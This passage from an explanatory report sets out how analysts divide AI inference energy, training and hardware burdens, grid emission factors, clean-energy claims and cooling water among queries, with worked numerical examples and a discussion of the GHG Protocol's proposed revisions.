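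Unlike chatbot users, some companies reserve accelerators by the hour. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) counts every contracted hour toward those companies' emissions, whether or not they use it. For customers who pay by the token, it instead adds 10% for idle machines, based on Google's data.

Other researchers don't attribute idle power to any particular program or request, but they reach opposite rules for handling it. *FaasMeter* (2024), a tool for measuring the energy use of small cloud programs, splits idle power evenly among the programs. *JouleShare* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts it before dividing the rest among requests, because the chip draws it no matter which requests run. The resulting shares are fine for comparing requests, but they don't add up to the total electricity used.

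### Energy within a batch

Batching lowers the energy per answer, but no meter can then measure how much one request used. Providers and analysts commonly divide the total energy among requests by token count. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, tested that rule against the Shapley value, a standard from game theory. The Shapley value assigns each request the energy it adds, averaged over every order in which the requests could have joined the batch.

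For a batch of eight requests, this meant running all 255 possible combinations of them on an H100. The table shows three of the eight requests. The token rule counts one output token as five input tokens, following OpenAI's and Anthropic's price lists. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules (J).

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Charge by weighted tokens | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,157 | 124 | 356 J | 127 J |
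| 987 | 413 | 228 J | 357 J |
| 204 | 67 | 40 J | 29 J |

The token rule assigns the request with the long prompt almost three times its fair share of the batch's energy. Shared work, mainly reading the model's parameters for the whole batch, used 84% of that energy. A request with 413 output tokens is involved in far more of those reads than one with 124, regardless of prompt length.

Luo and colleagues therefore propose assigning each request the energy used for its own processing plus an equal part of the shared energy in every step it joins. If a step has 3 J of shared energy and three requests, each is assigned 1 J. Once two of them have finished, the third is assigned all 3 J. This method comes close to the physical relation that ISO asks for, and it needs only the server's log and a short calibration.

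The error from counting tokens depends on how mixed the traffic is. *JouleShare* weighted input and output tokens equally and found that this rule assigned about a quarter of the energy to the wrong requests on average. The rule misplaced only 5% to 8% for ordinary chats of similar length, but 46% for one deliberate mixture of short and long requests. Those tests used small models in groups of eight, so the results may not carry over to a large service. Still, token counts look adequate for dividing energy among chats but risky for dividing it between chats and agents.

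A request's fair share of energy also depends on the other requests in its batch. When Luo and colleagues moved the same 32 requests from a batch of 32 to a batch of 256, their fair shares fell to between 29% and 86% of their original values. Even a perfect allocation therefore gives a request's energy use only on a particular server at a particular moment.

Cached text is harder to account for because the energy of a cache read is unknown. Llopis-Garcia counts a fresh input token as 0.30 of an output token and a cached one as 0.05, with a range of 0.02 to 0.10. Applied to the Climate Brink's average coding-agent prompt, those weights assign 76% of the energy to cache reads, or 56% to 87% across the range. The energy used to process the text initially must also be allocated. If a thousand users share one set of standing instructions, the system processes them for the first request and reuses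 the result for the other 999. Assigning all of that energy to the first request is simple, but it makes a query's estimate depend on whether it arrived first.

### Training and research

Fernandez and colleagues add the fixed burdens to each query like this:

*burden per query = burden of serving it + manufacture × hardware time used ÷ hardware lifetime + (experiments + training) ÷ lifetime queries*

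The last denominator, the number of requests a model serves over its lifetime, causes most of the difficulty because nobody knows it until the model retires. For the small open model OLMo 2 7B, for example, the per-query estimate remains extremely sensitive to this number until the model has served tens of billions of requests.

A hypothetical model used 18 million kWh in development. It answers 50 million queries a day and uses an average of 0.3 Wh to serve each one. With 30-day months, it answers 9 billion queries in 6 months and 36 billion in 24. Nine in ten queries are short (500 tokens) and free, and the rest are long (4,500 tokens) and paid. The table shows only the training energy that each rule adds.

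| Rule | Period | Short free query | Long paid query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per query | 6 months | 2.0 Wh | 2.0 Wh |
| Equal share per query | 24 months | 0.5 Wh | 0.5 Wh |
| By tokens | 24 months | 0.28 Wh | 2.5 Wh |
| By revenue | 24 months | 0 | 5.0 Wh |

The training run is the same in every row. If its energy is divided by years in service, the figure per query also depends on each year's traffic. For example, if half the energy is assigned to each of the two years and traffic doubles from 12 billion queries in the first year to 24 billion in the second, the training energy per query falls from 0.75 Wh to 0.38 Wh.

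Now suppose the company retires the model after 6 months and replaces it with a successor built from it. Developing the successor takes another 9 million kWh, and it answers 27 billion queries over the next 18 months, also at 0.3 Wh each. The analyst has to decide how much of the first model's training the successor inherits. These totals include the 0.3 Wh for serving:

| Who pays for the original training | Query to the first model | Query to the successor |
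|---|---|---|
| First model pays all | 2.3 Wh | 0.63 Wh |
| Each model pays half | 1.3 Wh | 0.97 Wh |
| Both pay in proportion to queries | 0.8 Wh | 1.13 Wh |

All three rules allocate the same 27 million kWh of development energy, but the successor looks nearly four times as efficient as its predecessor under the top rule and less efficient under the bottom one.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* favours the top rule for distillation, by analogy with recycled aluminium, where the recycler counts the energy of reprocessing the metal but not that of the original smelting. This encourages companies to reuse models, but it makes the later model's footprint look smaller. The framework spreads training over the model's actual life, however short. If the invented model were retired early, an analyst who had assumed 24 months would have to raise the training share from 0.5 to 2.0 Wh.

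### How published estimates spread training

Google leaves training out of its figure, and Mistral AI reports it separately from the answer. Two 2026 methods for corporate accounts do spread it over tokens, and they disagree widely:

| | *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* | Llopis-Garcia, largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Training emissions | 10,000 tonnes | 8,930 tonnes |
| Lifetime tokens | 100 trillion | 695 trillion |
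| Training per million tokens | 100 g | 13 g |

The two estimates start from similar training emissions, both taken from Meta's disclosures. Nearly all of the eightfold gap comes from the number of tokens they divide those emissions by. Llopis-Garcia extrapolates a year's tokens from a single OpenAI statement that GPT-5-Codex served over 40 trillion in its first three weeks. The calculation therefore divides the training emissions of a Meta model by the estimated usage of an OpenAI model. In *An open framework for AI emissions measurement*, Bistline calls training the largest source of uncertainty and recommends reporting it on a separate line.

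Both methods count only final training runs. Llopis-Garcia cites reconstructions in which those runs account for 10% to 23% of research and development computing at three AI companies. Including experiments and abandoned models would therefore multiply the training share several times.

Another method compares a company's development energy with its serving energy over the same period. This avoids guessing a model's lifetime, but it assigns today's queries some of the energy used to develop models that will come out later. Llopis-Garcia found ratios of development to serving energy between 0.67, based on a Google energy breakdown, and 2.5, based on a reconstruction of OpenAI's 2024 spending. For a query that takes 0.3 Wh to serve, those ratios would add 0.2 to 0.75 Wh.

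Ostrovsky's figure of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message also includes a share of development energy, but Ostrovsky doesn't state the size of that share or the rule used to assign it. If serving the message still takes 0.3 Wh, Epoch AI's earlier estimate, development adds about another 0.3 Wh. This ratio of about 1 falls within Llopis-Garcia's range. A fair comparison of the 0.6 Wh with Google's 0.24 Wh would exclude the development share.

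### Hardware manufacture

Machine time is a more natural basis for dividing the burden of hardware, because a machine working for one user is unavailable to others. Elsworth and colleagues use it to divide the manufacturing emissions of Google's machines, which account for most of the 0.010 grams per prompt that they add to the electricity emissions. This part of the footprint fell 36-fold between May 2024 and May 2025 as prompts needed fewer machine-hours, although chip manufacturing had not become 36 times cleaner.

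Llopis-Garcia's calculation starts with the emissions from making and delivering a server with eight accelerators, about 3,970 kg of CO2e. Over five years at 75% utilisation, the server works for 32,850 hours, so each working hour accounts for 121 grams. A mid-sized model generates about 36 million tokens in that hour, which comes to 3.3 grams per million tokens. A four-year life would raise this figure by 25%, and a six-year life would lower it by 17%.

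Utilisation also affects idle electricity, so an analyst shouldn't choose the two separately. If idle chips draw 30% of their working power, the multiplier for idle energy is:

*1 + 0.3 × (1 − utilisation) ÷ utilisation*

This gives the 10% addition mentioned above at 75% utilisation, and 20% at 60%. A study is inconsistent if it assumes busy machines when calculating the hardware share but many idle ones when calculating electricity use.

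*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives 17 grams per million tokens, five times Llopis-Garcia's figure for a mid-sized model, even though it starts from a much smaller footprint per accelerator (164 kg, compared with about 500 kg for an eighth of a server). It assumes that an accelerator handles 2.4 billion tokens a year, whereas Llopis-Garcia's numbers imply about 30 billion. Assumed throughput therefore affects these estimates more than the lifetime or the manufacturing data.

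Dividing the hardware's burden by time can still ignore why the hardware was bought. A company buys enough machines for its busiest hours, so a query at noon should arguably be assigned a larger share of that burden than one at 3 a.m. The survey *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) describes a Shapley-based method that accounts for peak provisioning when dividing the emissions from making processors and memory.

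### Prices as a substitute for energy

Analysts who have no physical data often estimate from spending or prices instead. Some companies multiply their AI spending by an average emission factor for the computing industry, while tools such as claude-carbon infer energy per token from a provider's price list. Both methods assume that a dollar buys the same amount of energy, or emissions, across the products they cover. For that to be true, profit margins, salaries and chip costs would have to make up a constant share of the price.

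*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* estimates a hypothetical company's emissions at 13.4 tonnes of CO2e a year using the industry average per dollar spent, but 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes using its token counts. The industry average gives a higher result because it includes cheap web hosting, which uses more electricity per dollar. Llopis-Garcia finds that spending-based results are 1.7 to 12.3 times the physical estimates, after adjusting for inflation. Both comparisons rely on modelled rather than metered energy, so they show how far the methods diverge but not which is right. Spending-based estimates could also be too low if a provider sells below cost.

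Estimating energy from price lists also causes more specific errors. If a provider halves its prices, the inferred energy per token halves even though actual energy use hasn't changed. Free users appear to use no energy. With Llopis-Garcia's weights, the price of a cache read implies that it uses about 0.03 times as much energy as an output token, but indirect physical evidence points to between 0.06 and 0.15 times. An agent's energy use could therefore be well above an estimate based on its bill. Prices are a better guide to energy use for open models sold by many competing hosts.

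Schneider and Mattia follow the GHG Protocol, the main standard for corporate emissions accounts, and use economic factors only where physical data are missing, too expensive or unverified. That is sensible for electricity, but revenue is easier to justify as a basis for dividing the burden of training, because companies train models to earn revenue and no physical relationship is available to use instead.

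### Does a query cause the training behind it?

A common objection to assigning queries any share of training energy is that this energy is already spent, so skipping a query saves none of it. On this view, skipping a 0.3 Wh query saves only 0.3 Wh, and adding 0.5 Wh for training overstates the saving as 0.8 Wh.

The usual reply is that companies train models because they expect people to use them, and would train fewer if demand collapsed. A single user has a tiny effect on that decision, but each query's share of training is also tiny.

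Both are right, but the objection concerns a consequential assessment, which estimates what a user's choice changes. An attributional assessment has to divide the whole burden, regardless of what any one user could have changed, because otherwise the shares won't add up to the total. The same difference arises with a shared server. Schneider and Mattia note that when a second, identical task joins one already running at 40% utilisation, power rises by only about 30%. If the server drew 100 watts before, it now draws 130. An attributional assessment assigns 65 watts to each task, even though adding the second increased the draw by only 30.

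When outputs can vary independently, *Geographical, technological and temporal delimitations in LCA* recommends modeling what changes when one of them changes. For idle machines and hardware, that means distinguishing a single extra query at night, which requires no new machines, from sustained growth in peak demand, which eventually requires more.

For training, the consequential share can be written as:

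*training caused per query = average training per query × responsiveness*

Responsiveness is the percentage by which development energy rises when sustained use rises by 1%. The invented model averages 0.5 Wh of development energy per query, so an extra query adds nothing if responsiveness is zero, as the objection claims, 0.2 Wh if it is 0.4, and the full 0.5 Wh if it is 1. The true value is hard to measure because companies also train models to keep up with competitors and to attract investors. Today's use can affect only the training of later models, so a consequential estimate would assign a query part of the energy for developing the next model and none of the energy for training the model that answers it.

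## Converting electricity into emissions: average, contracted and marginal power

Analysts convert a query's electricity use into greenhouse gas emissions with a location-based, market-based or marginal emission factor, and the choice can change the result several-fold. A location-based factor assigns a data centre its proportional share of the local grid's emissions, while a marginal factor estimates how much emissions rise when one more kilowatt-hour is used. A market-based factor depends on the company's contracts for electricity or certificates. A company that buys a wind farm's output can count that electricity as emission-free. It can also buy certificates, each representing a megawatt-hour of clean generation, which generators can sell separately from the electricity.

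Suppose a grid generates 100 billion kWh a year, 40 billion from wind and solar and 60 billion from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kWh. It emits 24 million tonnes, an average of 240 grams per kWh. If some customers have contracts for 20 billion kWh of the clean electricity, the others should use the residual mix, which is the average for the 80 billion kWh nobody has claimed, or 300 grams per kWh. Wind and solar already generate as much as the weather allows, so gas plants have to meet any extra demand, at 400 grams per kWh.

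| Factor | Grams per kWh | Emissions of a 0.24 Wh query |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 240 | 0.058 g |
| Market-based, customer with a clean contract | 0 | 0 g |
| Market-based, customer without one | 300 | 0.072 g |
| Marginal | 400 | 0.096 g |

If every customer uses the location-based factor, their emissions add up to the grid's 24 million tonnes. The same is true if everyone uses market-based factors, as long as customers without contracts use 300 grams. If those customers use the grid average of 240, the total is 4.8 million tonnes too low, because customers with and without contracts have both counted the same clean electricity.

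Multiplying all the grid's electricity by the marginal factor gives 40 million tonnes, far more than the grid emits. Marginal factors therefore can't be used to divide existing emissions among electricity users. They are used in consequential assessments, whereas location-based and market-based factors are used in attributional ones.

### Google's prompt under two factors

Elsworth and colleagues give both attributional factors for Google's data centres. In 2024, the location-based average was 345 grams per kWh. Clean-energy purchases lowered that by 251 grams, to a market-based factor of 94, which they used in their estimate.

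| | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Emission factor | 94 g per kWh | 345 g per kWh |
| Electricity emissions (0.24 Wh) | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |
| Mostly hardware manufacture | 0.010 g | 0.010 g |
| Total per prompt | 0.033 g | 0.093 g |

The machines use the same amount of energy in both columns, but total emissions nearly triple, from 0.03 grams to 0.09. Google publishes only the lower figure, although readers can calculate the higher one from the paper.

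The choice between market-based and location-based factors also affects the apparent rate of improvement. Elsworth and colleagues report that emissions per median prompt fell 44-fold in a year. The market-based factor fell from 135 to 94 grams between 2023 and 2024, while the location-based factor fell only from 366 to 345. With location-based factors, emissions would have fallen about 35-fold. Most of the improvement therefore came from lower energy use with either factor.

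Both factors are annual averages across all of Google's data centres, so they can't show the emissions of a prompt answered in a particular place at a particular hour. Google also uses the previous year's factors, because it publishes them only once a year.

### Short-run marginal factors

A grid operator must constantly keep supply equal to demand. It generally uses the cheapest available plants first, subject to the limits of the power lines. When someone switches on a lamp, a plant with spare capacity generates slightly more. This plant, called the marginal generator, often burns gas or coal, because wind and solar farms have no fuel to save for later. If the operator is already turning away surplus wind power, the lamp can use some of that surplus and add almost no emissions.

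GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation* (2025) calls the emission rate of these plants the operating margin, and considers it best suited to small, temporary changes. It lists several ways to estimate it:

- Grid operators already use an optimisation model to decide how much each plant generates. As a by-product, the model indicates which plants would respond to a change at each point on the grid.
- Statistical models use past data to estimate how emissions respond to demand, taking account of conditions such as the weather and the time of day.
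- Analysts can infer the marginal plant from the electricity price. If electricity costs $35 per megawatt-hour and gas costs $5 per million British thermal units (Btu), a gas plant that just breaks even burns 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour. That produces about 370 grams of CO2 per kWh.
- The crudest approach divides the change in the grid's emissions from one hour to the next by the change in demand.

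The last approach can give absurd results. Suppose demand rises by 1,000 MWh between 9 and 10 a.m., while solar output rises by 1,500 MWh and gas output falls by 500 MWh. Emissions fall while demand rises, so the calculation gives a negative emissions factor, which would mean that using more electricity reduces emissions. The price method can also go wrong, because it depends on the analyst knowing which fuel the marginal plant burns.

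Every marginal emissions factor, including those that grid operators publish every five minutes, depends on an estimate of what power plants would have emitted if a data centre had been switched off. The estimate is needed because meters can record only what each plant emitted in a given hour.

The GHG Protocol asked for opinions on these methods and summarised the replies in *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026). Of the 69 respondents who said which methods were appropriate, 70% accepted factors from operators' models for individual points on the grid, 64% accepted statistical models, and only 26% accepted the hour-to-hour difference. A few respondents rejected the whole idea and denied that marginal plants exist.

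PJM runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, and serves one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. Its *2016–2020 CO2, SO2 and NOX Emission Rates* (2021) gives marginal rates of 1,617 to 1,696 pounds of CO2 per megawatt-hour on weekdays in early 2016, or 733 to 769 grams per kWh. The Protocol's document uses about 800 pounds per megawatt-hour for an efficient gas plant and 2,000 for a coal plant. If these were the only kinds of marginal plant, coal would have been marginal about 70% of the time.

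| Source of the factor | Grams per kWh | Electricity emissions of a 0.24 Wh query |
|---|---|---|
| Google's contracts, 2024 | 94 | 0.023 g |
| Average of the grids Google uses, 2024 | 345 | 0.083 g |
| Marginal gas plant | 363 | 0.087 g |
| PJM's marginal plants, early 2016 (historical) | 733–769 | 0.18 g |
| Marginal coal plant | 907 | 0.22 g |

The PJM row is too old to use for a query today, but it shows how far a marginal factor can be from a typical average. Google's grid average is close to the gas plant's emission factor only by coincidence, because the average mixes coal and gas with plants that emit almost nothing.

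### Long-run marginal factors

Demand that lasts for years also affects which power plants companies build and which old ones they close. NREL, a US government laboratory, includes these effects in its dataset *Long-run Marginal Emission Rates for Electricity*, along with changes in how existing plants run. NREL intends these rates for changes in demand that last more than several years. A short-run factor treats power plants and transmission lines as fixed.

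The Protocol treats the structural part separately and calls it the build margin. The simplest estimate is the average emission rate of the plants most recently added to a grid. If 60% of the new generation came from wind and solar and 40% from gas at 363 grams per kWh, the build margin would be 145 grams per kWh. This estimate is easy to audit, and 70% of the respondents to that question found it appropriate. But it assumes that the next plants will resemble the last ones, which is doubtful on a grid that is changing quickly. It also leaves out retirements, so it would miss a coal plant that stays open because a data centre needs the power.

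Capacity expansion models can include power plant retirements. The analyst simulates the grid's development over several decades, adds some demand, runs the simulation again and compares the emissions. The result depends on assumptions about fuel prices, construction costs and government policy. It is harder to check than a short-run factor because the analyst has to guess which plants would exist as well as how much each would generate. Only 44% of respondents accepted this method.

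### Why a data centre differs from a lamp

A short-run marginal emissions factor is adequate for switching on a lamp, because nobody builds a power plant in response. But a data centre may draw hundreds of megawatts day and night for decades, and the utility usually knows about it years in advance. Planners can order new plants or postpone closures before the first server arrives, and a short-run factor leaves out the effects of those decisions.

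The size of a new load affects its emissions rate even in the short run. According to PJM's *Emissions* page, a significant change in how plants run could shift the marginal unit and therefore the marginal rate. Suppose a gas plant has 100 MW to spare and the next available plant burns coal. A data centre that needs 300 MW uses all of the spare gas capacity and 200 MW of coal, so its electricity causes average emissions of 726 grams per kWh, whereas the marginal factor published just before it started would have been 363 grams.

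For lasting changes, analysts often combine the two margins:

*combined factor = weight × build margin + (1 − weight) × operating margin*

The Protocol's document compares several rules for setting the weight. Older Protocol guidelines use a build-margin weight of 1 for plants that supply firm power around the clock. A United Nations crediting scheme uses 0.25 for wind and solar. For other plants, it starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.75 after seven to ten years. Under another proposal, the analyst uses the build margin from the start if grid planners anticipated the project. If they didn't, the analyst uses the operating margin for five years and then switches to the build margin.

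These rules are for new power plants. Applying them to data centres assumes that adding demand has the opposite effect to adding supply, which is a reasonable assumption for a steady load. The table applies the rules to a data centre that initially gets its power from an existing gas plant. In one case, its demand later keeps a coal plant open. In the other, it leads to new plants with the 60:40 mix above.

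| Rule | Coal plant stays open | New wind, solar and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Operating margin only | 363 g per kWh | 363 g per kWh |
| Equal weights | 635 | 254 |
| Operating margin for 5 years of 20, then build margin | 771 | 200 |
| Build margin only | 907 | 145 |

A 0.24 Wh query could therefore add from 0.035 to 0.22 grams. The lower number assumes the new plants would not otherwise have been built. The main uncertainty is how utilities respond to the demand, which no weighting rule can settle. For a steady load that planners expect, the bottom row is easier to defend than the top one, because the utility takes the data centre into account in its decisions.

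The short-run factor applies to any electricity that a single extra query adds, while the long-run factor applies when traffic grows enough that the company needs another data centre.

### Gas generators on the site

Some data-centre operators burn gas in their own generators instead of waiting for a grid connection. The emission factor for that electricity is the generators' emission rate. If an efficient plant emits 363 grams per kWh, a 0.24 Wh query causes 0.087 grams of emissions. Small or older turbines emit more per kWh, and the 363 grams exclude methane that leaks from wells and pipelines.

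On-site generation also changes where emissions appear in a company's accounts. Under the GHG Protocol, Scope 1 covers fuel burned in equipment the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 covers purchased electricity. Emissions from the company's own generators are Scope 1, so clean-electricity certificates don't reduce them.

Suppose a data centre generates 60% of its electricity from gas, buys the rest from the grid and covers those purchases with certificates. Its market-based Scope 2 emissions are zero. An analyst who uses only that factor would report zero emissions per query, although the site's electricity averages 218 grams per kWh. Elsworth and colleagues' formula avoids this problem in principle, because it has a separate term for Scope 1.

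If the site has no grid connection, each extra kilowatt-hour comes from its generators, so the average and short-run marginal factors are about the same. If the site is connected to the grid and its generators already run at full power, the extra electricity comes from the grid. The long-run effect is unusually clear in both cases, because the operator built the generators to supply that data centre.

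### The dispute over clean-energy claims

Companies usually match their clean-energy purchases to their electricity use over a whole year. A company can then claim that its data centre is 100% renewable by buying enough solar power, even though the data centre needs other power plants after sunset.

With hourly matching, a purchase counts only against electricity used in the same hour. Suppose a data centre uses 10 MWh by day and 10 MWh by night, and buys 20 MWh of solar power, all generated by day. Annual matching gives its electricity an emission factor of zero. Hourly matching covers only the daytime use, so if the unmatched electricity causes 400 grams per kWh, the average is 200 grams per kWh. A 0.24 Wh query would cause no emissions by day and 0.096 grams at night.

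Hourly matching requires certificates that record the hour of generation. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes Google's use of these granular certificates. This suggests that hourly tracking is possible for a very large buyer, but not that a small one could afford it.

Even perfect hourly matching doesn't establish that buying a wind farm's power reduced emissions, because the wind farm might have operated anyway. Additionality means that a project would not have happened without the buyer's support. A regulatory test excludes projects that the law already requires, and a timing test excludes those whose developers had decided to build before the contract was available. A financial test checks whether the contract made an unprofitable project viable. This measures additionality more directly, but it relies on confidential accounts. In the Protocol's consultation,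 64% of respondents to the question would make the regulatory test compulsory, 49% the timing test and 17% the financial test.

Another approach skips matching and estimates the effects on emissions directly. The analyst multiplies a company's electricity use by a marginal factor to get induced emissions, and the clean generation it supports by a marginal factor to get avoided emissions. The location of a project then matters a great deal. According to the Protocol's document, a solar farm in California or Spain, which already have plenty of solar power, has less effect than one in Georgia or Poland, which rely more on fossil fuels.

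In the hypothetical example below, a data centre uses 100 million kWh a year on a grid where gas is marginal. The company can buy the same amount of clean electricity in three ways. Hourly matching here also requires that the grid could plausibly deliver the electricity to the data centre. Unmatched electricity counts as gas, at 363 grams of CO2 per kWh. The local solar farm covers 40% of the data centre's use hour by hour, but three-quarters of its output replaces other solar power. The results are in tonnes of CO2.

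| Purchase | Annual matching | Hourly and deliverable | Induced minus avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates from an old, distant dam | 0 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| New solar farm on the same grid | 0 | 22,000 | 27,000 |
| New solar farm on a distant coal-heavy grid | 0 | 36,000 | −54,000 |

Annual matching makes all three purchases look equally good. Hourly matching favours the local solar farm, while the avoided-emissions calculation strongly favours the distant one. That last result assumes the company's money got the distant farm built. If the developer would have built it anyway, the figure returns to 36,000 tonnes.

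Regulators as well as academics have criticized the current rules. In September 2025, US state attorneys general wrote to technology companies about their renewable certificates, according to an open letter from the Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group. The GHG Protocol acknowledges that companies can report zero emissions using certificates that may not help to clean up the grid. Certificates also affect only the electricity part of a company's footprint. Holder (2026) reports in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* that Amazon's emissions rose even though it bought enough clean power to match its energy use worldwide.

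### The GHG Protocol's revision

The Protocol's rules for purchased electricity, the Scope 2 Guidance, date from 2015 and remain in force. They require a location-based total and, where a company has contractual information, a market-based total as well. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes the changes that the organisation proposed in October 2025:

- Large organisations would have to match their clean-energy claims to their use hour by hour. Smaller ones could continue with annual matching.
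- The clean electricity would have to come from a place that could plausibly supply the buyer.
- A company would have to use the residual mix for any electricity not covered by contracts or its standard utility supply. If no residual mix were available, it would use a fossil-fuel factor instead of the grid average.
- For the location-based total, companies would have to use the most precise factor that is free, public and credible.

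The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. According to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, so the result reflects the views of the people who would have to follow the rules more than those of the public. The Protocol has also said that a consultation is not a vote.

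Critics argue that strict matching would raise costs and discourage companies from buying clean energy at all. Many also say that the market-based method is meant to record purchases, so the electricity doesn't need a physical connection to its buyer. Supporters reply that claims should reflect when and where a company uses power, and that stricter rules would direct money to clean plants where and when they are needed. They add that a growing number of markets already have hourly matching. Stone reports in *'No longer fit for purpose'* that 13 investors with more than $1.2 trillion in assets also called for an update.

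Much of this dispute depends on how buyers would respond to stricter rules. If the rules drove many away, critics would be right that emissions could rise, even though the accounts had become more accurate. The consultation collected opinions about how buyers would respond but no measurements.

On 14 July 2026, the Protocol's standards board discussed the responses and considered a compromise that would give companies two market-based measures (GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026). One would require purchases to match in time and place and to support new capacity, while the other would allow annual matching and broad geographic boundaries. Each would permit different public claims. A large majority supported the idea in an informal poll, but the board made no decision and hasn't settled whether either measure would be compulsory.

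The Protocol is merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). GHG Protocol (2026) plans to consult on a combined draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final standard in the fourth quarter of 2028. It advises companies that want to adopt the new structure early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate actions separately, without subtracting one from another.

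Work on avoided emissions continues in a separate project, Actions and Market Instruments. Its consultation on electricity received 185 responses, more than half from the United States. Of the 133 people who answered the question, 63% rejected the proposed formula, which multiplies each clean-energy purchase by a marginal factor. This wasn't a general rejection of avoided-emissions accounting, since some opponents objected to the amount of hourly data required and others wanted the formula to include induced emissions too, as an earlier version had. Some respondents were also concerned that several parties could claim the same reduction and that different methods give very different results.

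Supporters consider it the only approach designed to measure real reductions. ACORE (2026), a US renewable-energy industry group, supports using it alongside the market-based method, but not as a replacement. WattTime, a non-profit that publishes marginal emission data, told Trellis that it could give companies more impact at lower cost than hourly matching.

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approves companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now in its new standard, Trellis reports. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Expert Working Group (EWG) Meeting Minutes* record strong opposition to hourly matching. Large electricity users will still have to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026) in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*.

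### Which factor to use

| Purpose | Suitable factor |
|---|---|
| Company inventory | location-based and market-based, reported side by side |
| Comparison of models | the same factor for every model, or energy alone |
| Choice of a data-centre site | long-run marginal factor for each region, or the generators' own rate for on-site power |
| Judging extra demand | short-run marginal if it is small and temporary; long-run marginal if it will last |

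A company's emissions inventory divides up existing emissions, so marginal factors don't belong in it. The location-based total reflects the grids where the company uses electricity, while the market-based total reflects the electricity and certificates it buys. If a company publishes only the market-based total, readers can't easily tell whether it used less electricity or bought more certificates.

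A model that uses less electricity than another can still cause more emissions if the companies running them have different emission factors. Suppose one model uses 0.3 Wh per answer at a company with a factor of 94 grams per kWh, and another uses 0.2 Wh at a company with a factor of 345. The first causes 0.028 grams of emissions per answer and the second 0.069. Applying the same factor to both removes the effect of the companies' contracts and locations.

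Choosing a data centre's site by average emission factors can favour the region where it would add more emissions. A region with plentiful hydropower might average 50 grams per kWh and export its surplus. A new data centre would leave less for its neighbours, who would burn gas instead, for a long-run factor of 363 grams. Another region might average 400 grams, but its utilities would meet the new demand mostly with wind power, for a long-run factor of 150. A data centre that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876 million kWh a year. By the averages, it would cause 44,000 tonnes of emissions a year in the hydropower region and 350,000 in the other. By the long-run factors, it would add 318,000 tonnes in the hydropower region and 131,000 in the other.

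The same long-run factors apply to the decision whether to build the data centre. Because these factors are uncertain, the analyst should calculate emissions for several plausible responses by the utilities, such as keeping a coal plant open or building more wind power. If the plan includes a clean-energy contract, the analyst should report its avoided emissions on a separate line, with evidence that the clean-energy project depends on the contract.

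## Counting water: cooling, power generation and local scarcity

Published figures for the water used by a single chatbot answer range from Google's 0.26 millilitres (mL), about five drops, to the half litre that a 2024 newspaper article gave for one short email. Some estimates leave out the water that power plants consume. The effect of using a litre of water also depends on the place and time, unlike the effect of emitting a gram of carbon dioxide.

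### Cooling towers, closed loops and dry coolers

Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A cooling tower that removed all the heat from one kilowatt-hour of computing this way would therefore consume about 1.5 litres. Google's average of 1.15 litres is lower, presumably because some of its sites evaporate little or no water for part of the year.

The water that doesn't evaporate goes round again, but the minerals stay behind and build up. Li and colleagues report that operators can reuse the water for about 3 to 10 cycles before they have to drain it. If minerals reach five times their original concentration, one litre in every five that the operator adds has to go down the drain:

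*share of withdrawal consumed = 1 − 1 ÷ cycles*

A cooling tower running at five cycles of concentration consumes 80% of the water it withdraws, the same as Google's average. At that rate, the 0.26 mL that a Gemini prompt consumes requires a withdrawal of about 0.33 mL.

The difference between water withdrawn and water consumed is much larger at power plants, many of which take in river water, warm it and return nearly all of it. Li and colleagues project that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 but consume only 0.38 to 0.60 billion. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) gives the withdrawal range as AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues normally use for consumption.

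The term "closed-loop cooling" can also mislead, because only the loop through the servers is closed, and the building may still release the heat by evaporation. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a data centre under construction that has a closed loop but has still secured 8 million gallons (30 million litres) of water a day for the hottest weather.

Generating the extra electricity for dry coolers also consumes water. In Nevada, one company's data centre that relies mainly on non-evaporative cooling has an annual PUE 6.4% to 10.2% higher than the company's evaporatively cooled one. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that power plants consume 4.52 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour that American data centres use. The table applies that factor to a hypothetical data centre whose PUE would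 rise by 8% with dry cooling.

| Per kWh of computing | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| On-site water | 1.15 L | 0 L |
| Off-site water | 4.97 L | 5.38 L |
| Total | 6.12 L | 5.38 L |

Dry cooling saves 1.15 litres of water at the data centre and adds 0.41 litres at power plants. In this case it reduces total water consumption, but it uses 8% more electricity and so causes more emissions.

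An average factor only roughly estimates the effect of that choice. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) instead simulates the grid with and without a data centre, identifies the generators that change their output, and assigns their extra water use to the river basins where they are located. The result is the water equivalent of a marginal emission factor. If the extra power came from wind or solar farms, it would require almost no water.

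### Google's 0.26 mL

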